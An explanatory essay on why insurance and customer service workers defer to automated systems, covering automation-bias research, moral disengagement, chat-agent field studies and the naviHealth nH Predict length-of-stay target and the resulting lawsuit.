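# Deference to Automated Decisions and Loss of Responsibility among Insurance and Customer Service Workers

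## The jobs, the systems and the claim to be tested

Insurers and customer service departments make large numbers of small decisions about people, such as whether to pay a claim, approve a treatment, refund a fare or waive a fee. Software now makes, recommends or limits many of these decisions, and an employee passes on the result. Deference here means acting on a system's output without checking it, or despite disagreeing with it. An override is a worker's decision to depart from the system's recommendation.

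According to a common view, workers who follow the system escape guilt because "the computer decided", and customers harmed by a mistake find nobody who answers for it. This view combines several questions that psychologists, lawyers and organisational researchers usually study separately.

### What the workers may decide

A claims adjuster investigates a loss, works out whether the policy covers it and settles on a sum. The United States had 389,700 adjusters, appraisers, examiners and investigators in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*. The adjuster gathers photographs and statements into a report, and once an examiner has reviewed and approved it, the adjuster negotiates with the policyholder. *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, from the US occupational database O*NET OnLine, lists paying claims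 "within designated authority level" among adjusters' tasks. In practice, this means they can pay up to an amount that the employer sets for each person. They cannot change the policy wording or the guidelines the examiner uses to check the file. The Bureau says an insurer's adjusters aim to save the company as much money as possible.

"Case manager" covers different jobs at different insurers. In health insurance it is often a nurse who follows a patient's care, arranges services, or reviews whether a treatment or nursing-home stay still meets the criteria for cover. UnitedHealthcare's *Utilization Management Program Description (UMPD)* (2024) describes the sequence at one of the largest US insurers. Intake staff collect the details and may approve some services under set policies, while cases that need clinical review go to nurses or other clinical reviewers. Refusing a request takes more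 seniority than approving one. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of US public insurance for older and disabled people. A federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a physician or another licensed health professional with suitable expertise to review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. That paragraph of the rule does not specify how long the review must take or how much of the file the reviewer must read.

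Call-centre agents have the narrowest powers of the three. They explain decisions, correct account details, and grant refunds or credits up to a limit, above which they refer the customer to a supervisor or another department. When a customer calls about a refused insurance claim, the agent usually cannot reopen the claim and may see only a short reason code.

### How software enters the work

The oldest form is the script, which fixes the questions an agent asks and often the words. An agent can depart from a script by saying something else, though a supervisor who listens to the recording may mark it as a fault. A blocking rule is stricter. If the refund button is grey because the customer bought the item 31 days ago, the agent can't use it, however strongly they believe the refund is justified. Scripts and blocking rules mostly belong to rule-based systems, which apply conditions written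 by people, so somebody in the company can in principle find the condition and read it.

Scores and predicted numbers usually come from models that learn patterns from data. A score places a case on a scale, such as the likelihood of fraud. A predicted number is a quantity used directly in the decision, such as the number of days a patient will need in a nursing home or the cost of a repair, which software can already estimate from photographs of the damage. In both cases the worker still formally decides. In Claims Journal's *The Adjuster’s Year Ahead* (2026), Rami Hashish, a forensic biomechanist who works as an expert witness on injury claims, describes an override in which the system gives an 87% probability of a soft-tissue injury, and the adjuster reviews the imaging, disagrees and records the reasons.

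Hashish also thinks fewer adjusters will be able to do this. Beginners learn on small claims under supervision, but he says software is taking over those claims, so new adjusters meet hard cases before they have learned what a normal one looks like. He runs a company in the field and offers experience rather than data. If he is right, workers would keep the formal power to override but lose the skill to use it.

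Drafted replies are more recent. A language model writes the refusal letter or the answer to a customer's question, and the worker edits it or just sends it. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report from the association of US state insurance commissioners, describes one insurer that requires its call-centre agents to check a chatbot's answers against older information sources. In a fully automated decision, no employee looks at the case before the result takes effect. Full automation can be limited to approvals. Another insurer in the survey described a model meant to approve a request or pass it to a human reviewer, and never to deny it.

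A worker shown a score can override it but may choose not to, perhaps because she trusts it or because overriding it takes time, while a worker facing a blocked button has no such choice. Both pass on the system's answer, but a study of how much people trust algorithms can explain only why the first worker does so.

### How common the systems are

News reports often repeat that 84% of US health insurers use AI. The figure comes from the commissioners' survey, in which regulators in sixteen states questioned insurers between October 2024 and January 2025. Of 93 companies, 78 used AI or machine learning for some purpose. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reported this as 84% using it for "sensitive processes", including prior authorisation, the requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The survey does not support this, because an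 insurer that used a model only in marketing counted towards the 84%. The survey's definition of AI also included generalised linear models, a long-established statistical technique, but excluded fixed scorecards and automated phone menus.

Fewer insurers use AI for the decisions at issue here. NAIC counted 31 of the 93 companies (about a third) with AI in production in claims adjudication and 18 (about a fifth) in prior authorisation. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), gives 62% and 29% for the same two areas. Those percentages match NAIC's counts only if they are shares of the responses that reported AI in the area or a plan for it (31 of 50 and 18 of 62), which leaves out every insurer with neither.

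The insurers surveyed were much more likely to use AI to approve prior authorisations than to deny them. Among the 76 companies that sell individual medical cover, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorisations for approval, and 29 of these had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring it for denial, and four of these had it in production. The survey's summary counts all nine, or 12% of the companies, as ones that "use" AI for denial.

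It is harder to establish how much the software decides alone. The survey asked companies to divide their algorithms between automation (nobody intervenes), augmentation (the model suggests an answer and a person decides) and support (the model only supplies information). Of 84 companies, 54 put automation at zero, 21 put it at 5%, and only two went as high as 75%. This is weak evidence that people remain in charge. Seventeen companies put all or nearly all their algorithms under "other". The percentages also count algorithms, not decisions, so a model that handles a million claims counts the same as one that handles ten. One irritated respondent asked whether to answer by the number of decisions or by their impact. "Augmentation" also includes cases where a person accepts every suggestion without reading it.

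Humphreys reports that 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore using it. However, the car and home surveys excluded the linear models that the health and life surveys included.

The available figures for customer service come from the companies and count contacts, so they give little information about decisions. *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026) cites two Australian examples. Commonwealth Bank's AI platform handles more than 2 million conversations a month, and self-service AI supported 55% of Australia Post's customer enquiries in 2025. Neither figure distinguishes a question about opening hours from a disputed charge. Septianto also cites a survey of 1,031 Australians, in which 78% had used automated customer service and 39% were satisfied with it.

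### One claim, from intake to complaint

Suppose a homeowner returns from a weekend away to a ruined kitchen floor and claims $4,800. The case is invented.

A call-centre agent takes the first call and asks the scripted question about the cause. The menu lists "burst pipe", which the policy covers, and "gradual leak", which it excludes. The caller says the pipe "was leaking", so the agent picks "gradual leak". One more question would have changed the result, and the agent was free to ask it if there was time.

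Overnight, a rule marks the loss as excluded. A machine-learning model estimates the damage at $3,900 from the photographs, and a language model drafts a refusal. No employee acts at this stage. The people who wrote the menu could have prevented the error months earlier by adding a "not sure" option.

The next morning, the adjuster opens the file and finds a plumber's invoice recording that a joint failed suddenly. She may pay claims of up to $5,000, but to pay on an excluded cause she must enter a reason and get the examiner's consent. She thinks the refusal is probably wrong, but she sends it. She is better placed than anyone else involved to see the mistake, and she could correct it, though the process is tedious.

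The examiner sees a cause code, an exclusion and a letter that all agree, and approves the file. He could have sent it back only if he had opened the invoice.

The homeowner phones, and a different agent reads out the reason. The agent believes the homeowner but can only log a complaint. The complaints handler has the power to reopen the claim, but he checks whether staff followed the procedure, finds that they did, and upholds the refusal. Correcting the cause code would have settled the matter, but Humphreys reports that only 42% of the surveyed health insurers let consumers correct data used in claims decisions where credit-reporting law does not already cover the data. Once the refusal is upheld, the homeowner can go to a regulator or a court, if the sum seems worth the trouble.

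Several people could have changed this result, but the agent who finally heard the homeowner out could not. The people who wrote the menu never learned that it had failed. The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that keeps complaints from anyone able to change the decision. The error came from the two-option menu, not from either of the two learned models that processed the file.

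### Five claims

The common view, applied to a case like this, makes five separate claims:

1. Workers defer to the system.
2. They feel less responsible for the outcome when they do.
3. They suffer less.
4. Nobody answers for errors.
5. AI is the cause.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. The adjuster deferred, but she may have done so to save twenty minutes and still seen the refusal as entirely her own doing. A worker who feels no responsibility can still suffer, because it is unpleasant to watch a stranger lose money unjustly. Nor does a worker's state of mind determine whether anyone answers for errors. Adjusters might feel nothing at a company whose appeals office reads every invoice and pays when it should, or lie awake over files at a company where nobody has the power to reopen them. The first four claims could all hold in a call centre that ran on paper scripts,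 so showing that AI is the cause requires comparing it with what came before.

"Responsibility" has at least three meanings here, and arguments about this subject go wrong most easily when they confuse them. Felt responsibility is how far a worker regards an outcome as their own doing. Blame is how far other people hold someone responsible for it. Accountability is an arrangement under which someone must explain a decision, can face sanctions for it and can correct it. In the kitchen-floor case, the homeowner may blame the agent on the phone, who did nothing wrong, while the adjuster privately feels responsible. Accountability is split between the agent, who has to explain the refusal but cannot correct it, and the complaints handler, who can correct it but explains only that staff followed the procedure.

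### Moral disengagement, distress and injury

The theory usually cited to support the claim that workers feel less responsible is moral disengagement, which the psychologist Albert Bandura developed from the 1980s onwards. In his account, people mostly keep to their moral standards because they expect to reproach themselves if they do not. Something has to activate this self-censure, and people can prevent that without changing their standards. Bandura described eight ways they do this, including finding a worthy purpose for the act, comparing it with something worse, and giving it a harmless name, such as "non-certification" for a refusal. People can also ignore the consequences, blame the victim, or stop seeing the victim as fully human.

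The remaining two concern responsibility, and writers on automation often merge them. Displacement of responsibility means placing it on an authority, such as a manager or a system, and a single worker can do this by saying "I don't make the rules." Diffusion of responsibility means that each person's share shrinks when several take part, even if no authority is involved, as when an agent only chose a code and an examiner only checked consistency. The two also call for different remedies. If a company names a single adjuster as the decision-maker on each file, it removes much of the diffusion, but she can still tell herself that she was following instructions.

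Bandura's idea of displacement of responsibility fits software awkwardly because he had in mind human authorities, who, unlike a scoring model, can say "I take responsibility for this". A worker who says "the system won't let me" may be placing responsibility on the software or on the managers who bought it, and these could affect her conscience differently.

The theory predicts less suffering only where the suffering comes from self-censure. Two established concepts also cover suffering from other sources. Moral distress is the immediate strain of acting, or having to act, against one's own moral judgement. An adjuster may feel it as soon as she sends a refusal she believes is wrong.

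Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's moral beliefs, or from betrayal by an authority. Clinicians developed the concept while working with combat veterans, and researchers later applied it to health care staff and other workers. Because witnessing or betrayal alone can cause it, a worker who holds her employer fully responsible could still suffer it.

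## Why workers trust a system's answer over their own

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the system's wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

The examiner in the kitchen-floor case made an omission error when he approved the file without opening the plumber's invoice. If he had read the invoice and decided the plumber must be mistaken, he would have made a commission error. Neither term fits the adjuster's conduct well, because she doubted the refusal but sent it anyway.

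### The flight simulator experiments

The early research was on cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic simulator, half of them with the aid, and those who relied only on their flight instruments did better, with far higher response rates.

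*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's performance on the same events with and without an automated aid, to test whether people who monitor dials for an hour get careless whatever equipment they have. The omission errors depended on having the aid, so general complacency did not explain them. People with the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked properly. These experiments include failures by design, so they show how people behave when an aid fails, but not whether a workplace, where failures may be rarer, would be better off without one.

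Professional training did not prevent over-reliance on automation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of highly computerised aircraft simulated flights in which they could make errors of omission or commission. They found that making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect overall. Mosier's research also found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

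Later experiments separated three ways in which people fail to use evidence that contradicts a system's answer. Some stop looking for it or check only part of it, some find it and dismiss it, and others look straight at it without taking it in. An adjuster could mishandle the plumber's invoice in any of these ways, and an auditor who saw only the finished file could not tell which had happened.

Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe the causes of an error and so lead to the wrong remedy. Employers tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. Training might help an adjuster who dismisses invoices too readily, but if the software lists the invoice eleventh among fourteen attachments, a better screen layout would probably help more.

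### What recent reviews find for AI

Most of this early work used alarms and rule-based aids. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It also notes that the bias varies in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable the person deciding is, so no single rate applies to all AI.

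In one experiment, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions they were told came from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Either finding could explain deference in an insurer's office, but attitude concerns trust, while effort depends on how the task is designed. An adjuster who must type a reason and wait for the examiner's consent to override the software faces more extra effort than the participants did, and that would discourage her even if she distrusted the software.

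Expertise only partly protects people from trusting a system's wrong answer. Wrong recommendations from a decision-support system have made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. A claims handler who edits a refusal letter drafted by a language model might likewise come to find the refusal reasonable. She would then truthfully report that she agreed with the decision, so comparing her view with the system's afterwards would reveal no deference.

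Computers' reputation probably matters as well. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observes that computers' recommendations can seem rational or infallible. He adds that decision-makers may follow them to reduce their own responsibility, which is a different motive from believing them.

### When following the system produces fewer errors

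Deference can still be rational. A worker who knows that the system is right more often than she is has a good reason to follow it, even when she disagrees.

Suppose an adjuster handles 1,000 claims, each of which should be either paid or refused. In this invented example, the system is right on 92% of the claims and the adjuster, working alone, is right on 85%, so the system is wrong on 80 claims and she is wrong on 150. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning she is just as likely to be wrong on a claim whether or not the system is.

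The worker and the system disagree on 206 claims. The system is right on 138 of them and she is right on the other 68. When she thinks a refusal is mistaken and knows nothing else about the case, the odds are therefore about two to one that the refusal is correct. Following the system every time produces 80 errors, made up of those 68 and another 12 that she would also have got wrong. She will remember the 68, because in each of them she was right and the customer lost out.

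She can do better than 80 only if more than half of her overrides are correct, because each correct override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error.

| How she decides | Overrides | Of which right | Errors in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 | – | 80 |
| Always follows her own view | 206 | 68 | 150 |
| Overrides when she feels sure | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Overrides when a document contradicts the system | 40 | 36 | 48 |

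In the third row she picks cases somewhat better than chance. She is right in 40% of her overrides, compared with 33% across all the disagreements, but she still does worse than if she had never intervened. Overriding works in the fourth row because she has information that the system lacked or misread, and she knows it. The plumber's invoice is this kind of information. The adjuster in the kitchen-floor case cannot defend sending the refusal by citing the system's better average, because her file contained evidence that the case was an exception.

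A more accurate system makes it harder for an adjuster to tell when to overrule it. If the system were right on 98% of claims and the adjuster still on 85%, it would be right in about nine disagreements out of ten. It would make only 20 errors in 1,000 claims, which would give her little practice at recognising them. Practice matters. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

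The arithmetic treats a wrongful refusal and a mistaken payment as equal errors, though the refusal is worse for a family with a ruined kitchen. It also assumes that the adjuster and the system err independently, which is doubtful when both work from the same wrong cause code, because they will then tend to make the same mistake and disagree less often. Workers seldom start with reliable figures for their own accuracy or the system's. They have to estimate both from experience, and Bengio and colleagues report that people's first encounters with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

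### Algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Other research finds that people follow algorithms too little. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, summarise work on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid or abandon an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake. In a study they cite, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will abandon an algorithm after minor errors. Other studies describe workers who override recommendations because they prefer their own expertise. In the example above, an adjuster who stopped trusting the system after one bad refusal and went back to deciding alone would make 150 errors instead of 80.

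People are less averse to algorithms when they can adjust the output, understand how the algorithm works, or regard the task as objective. Repair costs probably seem objective to most adjusters, but the decision to give a loyal customer a goodwill refund probably doesn't, so an agent may accept a model's damage estimate but resist its answer on the refund.

People can show automation bias and algorithm aversion towards the same system at different times. In experiments with automated aids, a failure that people noticed affected them more strongly than a run of correct results. What a worker learns about a system therefore depends on whether she finds out about its errors. When a chat agent sends a wrong diagnosis, the customer objects within a minute. An adjuster who sends a wrong refusal may never hear of it, because any appeal can go to a different department. On this reasoning, aversion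 should be more common in call centres and automation bias more common in claims departments, though no study has compared the two.

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prejudices and doubting it when it does not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern, but they were tested shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory decisions on childcare benefits, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert. The evidence for selective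 adherence is mixed, and it concerns public administration.

If the effect occurs in insurance, counting overrides would not reveal it. A fraud investigator who accepts high scores for claimants from one district and questions them for everyone else might override the system as often as a careful colleague. The errors would fall on claimants from that district even if the scoring model treated every district alike.

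### What support agents do with suggestions they may ignore

Experiments on students and survey panels give little idea of how often working agents follow a system. The best-known field evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to small US businesses on behalf of a large US software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem.

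The company introduced an assistant built on a language model from OpenAI's GPT family. The assistant's supplier had trained the model further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The assistant showed suggested replies and links to technical documents only to the agent, who could send, edit or ignore a suggestion. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

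Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and the middle half of the monthly figures for individual agents lay between 23% and 50%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. At the start, agents with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions, and those with less than three months followed 37%. All groups followed more over time, but the longer-serving agents increased fastest, and the difference was gone after five months. Agents' skill made little difference at any stage.

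The increase may have come from agents learning that the suggestions were good. Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth of agents who followed them least in the first month and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed them most, though agents who chose to follow them may have differed in other ways. Some agents evidently learned from the advice too, since those who had followed it closely still handled chats faster when the software broke down than they had before it arrived. In the tumour study, by contrast, skill declined.

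It is harder to explain why the best agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, since they gained little speed and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have relied on the tool too much, accepting adequate replies when they could have written better ones.

A first draft of the paper appeared in 2023 and the journal version in 2025, but the data are older, because the company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Ni and colleagues report a newer randomised trial, held at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba between 23 January and 19 February 2024. It covered 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job, of whom 2,895 received an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed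 solution.

These agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats, sending it unchanged in 17.1% and editing it first in 4.4%. Of the agents, 17.9% never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat. Use rose over the four weeks, and nearly all of the increase came from suggestions sent unedited. Agents used the assistant less when they were handling more chats at once, so being busier does not always make people rely more on automation.

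Use of suggestions differed clearly by skill at Alibaba, unlike at the software company. The fifth of agents with the lowest customer ratings before the trial used suggestions at a rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for the fifth with the highest. The trial may have been too short for the groups' rates to converge, and Alibaba's highest-rated agents were only the best among newcomers.

### Can they tell which suggestions are wrong?

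The invented example depended on whether the worker could recognise the exceptions, and Alibaba's records allow a rough test of this. Ni and colleagues compared the problem named in each suggestion with the category the agent recorded when the chat ended. A mismatch usually implies that the suggestion named the wrong problem, but an agent who accepted a wrong diagnosis might also record it, which would hide the error.

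The lowest-rated fifth of agents adopted 40.4% of matching suggestions and 37.0% of mismatched ones, while the highest-rated fifth adopted 19.7% and 15.5%. The gap was three to four percentage points in both groups, but it was proportionally larger among the best agents, who adopted mismatched suggestions about a fifth less often than matching ones, compared with about a twelfth less often among the weakest. Still, the best agents rejected 80% of the matching suggestions, so their low rate of use came mostly from a general reluctance to use suggestions rather than from spotting errors.

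An agent who ignores a suggestion may type the same solution in her own words, so these refusals are not overrides like those in the claims example, and most of them probably did no harm. Speed may partly explain why agents were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They took six to eight seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion, which is enough to read two lines of text but hardly enough to check an order's history.

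Laboratory experiments also suggest that people can't reliably tell when to override a system. A meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. If people could reliably tell when to override, the combination should have beaten both. The average includes successes as well as failures, though, and the software company's agents did gain from their assistant.

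### How much deference is voluntary

An agent who reads a suggested reply, agrees with it and sends it is using their own judgement rather than deferring to the system. The Alibaba figure of 21.5% of chats is therefore closer to an upper limit on deference in those chats than to an estimate of it. The software company's 38% also includes replies that agents had checked, but it is a share of suggestions, so it cannot be compared directly with the Alibaba figure. Support agents who were free to ignore the system usually did. Some agents still deferred when they didn't have to, and this deference grew with exposure at both companies.

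Even these agents were under some pressure, since managers at the software company estimated that bonuses, which usually rewarded fast and successful chats, made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. The assistants also dated from 2020 and 2023, and agents might well follow today's stronger models more often and with better reason.

The largest difference from insurance is how much work it takes to reject the system's answer. A chat agent who ignores a suggested reply has to write her own, which is part of her job and takes about a minute. An adjuster who rejects the system's refusal of a claim has to reopen a finished decision, give a reason in writing and persuade an examiner. In the labelling experiment, extra effort alone made people correct fewer errors, so adjusters probably defer more than these chat agents do, even before managers set any targets.

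## How targets, time and discipline make workers follow the system

If the support agents in the two chat studies ignored a suggestion, they only had to type a reply themselves. Some insurance workers have had much more to lose. The best-documented case is naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage insurers. Former employees say they risked their jobs if patients stayed in nursing homes longer than the company's software predicted.

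UnitedHealth Group, which also owns UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. Most public knowledge of naviHealth's methods comes from four articles by Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, who drew on internal documents and interviews. They spoke to only a handful of current and former employees, nearly all of them anonymous. UnitedHealth rejects their account of how staff used the software.

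### What nH Predict calculates

The software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. A case manager, usually a nurse or a therapist, types in the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions from drop-down menus, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and whether he can read and understand a newspaper. The software then finds similar patients in a database of about 6 million and returns an expected length of stay, a discharge date, the amount of therapy and the help the patient will probably need at home. Within minutes, it estimated a stay of 17 days for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

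The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that stays also depend on family support, the accessibility of the patient's home and the patient's ability to pay. If a patient left on day 12 because her money ran out, the database records a 12-day stay. NaviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

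Even a good estimate made on admission leaves out later events, such as pneumonia or a fall, that the case manager will know about. In the invented claims example, overriding the system was worthwhile when the worker had information of this kind. Several former employees thought nH Predict helped them understand what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to what managers did with its estimate.

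### A target counted in days

Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers began to treat the predicted discharge date as a goal after the 2020 purchase. Managers questioned staff who tried to extend a stay, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. According to internal documents, case managers in 2022 were to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had projected, and in 2023 the limit fell to less than 1%.

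The gap applied to the total days for all of a case manager's patients. If the software allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay 101 days at most. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a predicted stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days. A 3% margin would give her almost 14 extra days to distribute, and a 1% margin would give her between four and five. With the 1% margin, one patient who needed another week would put her over the limit unless somebody else left early.

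The 2023 target may have been less strict than this suggests. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. If short stays count at their real length, then when a patient gets worse and returns to hospital on day 3 of a predicted 17, the case manager's figures improve and the other patients have 14 more days to use. Not everyone met the target. A presentation to staff showed a group of case managers under the target early in 2023 and over it by the summer.

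A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed it, but would not apply it to an individual patient or judge an employee by it alone. The documents contradict part of this, since one listed the target among a case manager's own goals for the year and the presentation tracked results month by month. The target affected every decision to extend a stay, because each extra day counted against the same small allowance, though it may well be true that nobody applied the target to a single patient.

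Former employees said they could be disciplined, and even dismissed, for missing the target. Ross and Herman name only one of them, Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth dismissed in the spring of 2023 after putting her on a performance plan. She said the reasons were missed performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her case shows that the target could count against someone, but not that missing it was enough to get her dismissed.

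Lynch also said a supervisor had told her too many of her patients were appealing and asked whether she was finding out why. A case manager could therefore get into trouble for refusing to extend care as well as for extending it. But Lynch's impression was that managers wanted her to reduce appeals by explaining the prediction better.

### Objections inside the company

In 2021 employees in at least two states complained in internal messages that the company was ending payment for patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of those patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled treatment. One employee had raised such a case twice without success. A lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, told STAT that she could not say without knowing all the details whether the refusals broke the rules.

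The complaints were about one physician reviewer who kept rejecting case managers' recommendations. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told staff to keep documenting their cases. The supervisor also said some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases. A senior manager later told STAT that the company had not known about these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

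A NaviHealth training document told case managers how to answer nursing homes that resisted a discharge. If a nurse argued that a patient would be unsafe at home, they were to say, among other things, that the projection was based on similar patients around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the wording was meant to draw out evidence from the nursing home. A nurse with a specific answer could supply that evidence, but the question leaves her to prove the prediction wrong.

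Some limits on staff did not depend on a prediction. Until November 2023, the staff who screened requests for nursing-home care could not approve them for most patients who already lived permanently in a nursing home. They had to pass these requests to a physician, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth said that these cases were complex enough to need a doctor and that it did not know its refusal rates. After managers lifted the restriction, the current employee said, they asked staff to enter each approval for such a patient in a spreadsheet. She refused to do so. NaviHealth's spokesperson knew of no such instruction. If managers did ask staff to record approvals but not refusals, they added a little work to each approval.

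### The company's account in court

UnitedHealth has always said that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not decide coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) sets out that position in most detail. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, may approve care but not refuse it. They use the tool to help choose when to review whether a stay should continue, but they set the schedule themselves. If a coordinator cannot tell whether the patient still qualifies, they pass the case to a physician, called a medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria to that patient without relying on nH Predict.

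Part of this is compatible with STAT's reporting. A tool can influence when payment ends without appearing in the reasons for a refusal, because it helps set the day when someone reviews whether payment should end. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected.

The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, is hard to reconcile with the company's account. In 2019 she received an estimate of 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate and said she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This shows that the director knew the estimate despite being supposed to judge without it. However, the director may have cited it without depending on it, and the case happened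 before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

The two sides also disagree about who could extend a stay. The company states that coordinators can approve further care themselves, but the former case managers described asking for extensions and mostly not getting them. Practice may have changed between 2023 and 2026, or coordinators may have had a formal power that they did not feel free to use. Staff records, which have become part of a lawsuit, would help settle this.

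### Where the Lokken case stands

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, the same day STAT published its article on the 1% target. One of the patients, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing-home care after 20 July 2022. According to his family, he had received only two and a half weeks of physical therapy by then.

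In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the families allege that the company set the 1% target and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. They cite STAT for both claims, so the complaint adds no independent evidence. Their much-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate refers to the share of refusals reversed on appeal, which does not measure how often its predictions are wrong.

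In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two claims about the insurance contract proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. Pressure on case managers is only indirectly relevant to this question. If a physician signed every refusal, the families would have to show that the physicians did not actually make the decisions.

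The families asked for records of staff pay and discipline, which UnitedHealth called irrelevant and burdensome to produce. On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted the families' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, reports that the company must hand over performance reviews and pay data for care coordinators and medical directors. Interviews with a few former employees cannot show whether coordinators who went over the target lost pay or jobs more often than those who met it, but these records could.

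No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a whole class of patients, and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial. On 1 September, she allowed the defendants to amend their answer, moved the families' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, and told both sides to propose further extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of filings includes another scheduling order on 18 September, so the later dates may have moved as well.

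### Doctors who sign

Ross and Herman report that naviHealth's physicians sided with the algorithm even when case managers argued that a patient needed more time, although physicians' greater training and formal power to decide might be expected to make them resist a system more than nurses and therapists do. An outsider can't tell whether a physician followed the prediction or read the file and reached the same answer under Medicare's rules. The antibiotics cases are the hardest to explain as the result of a physician's own reading of the file.

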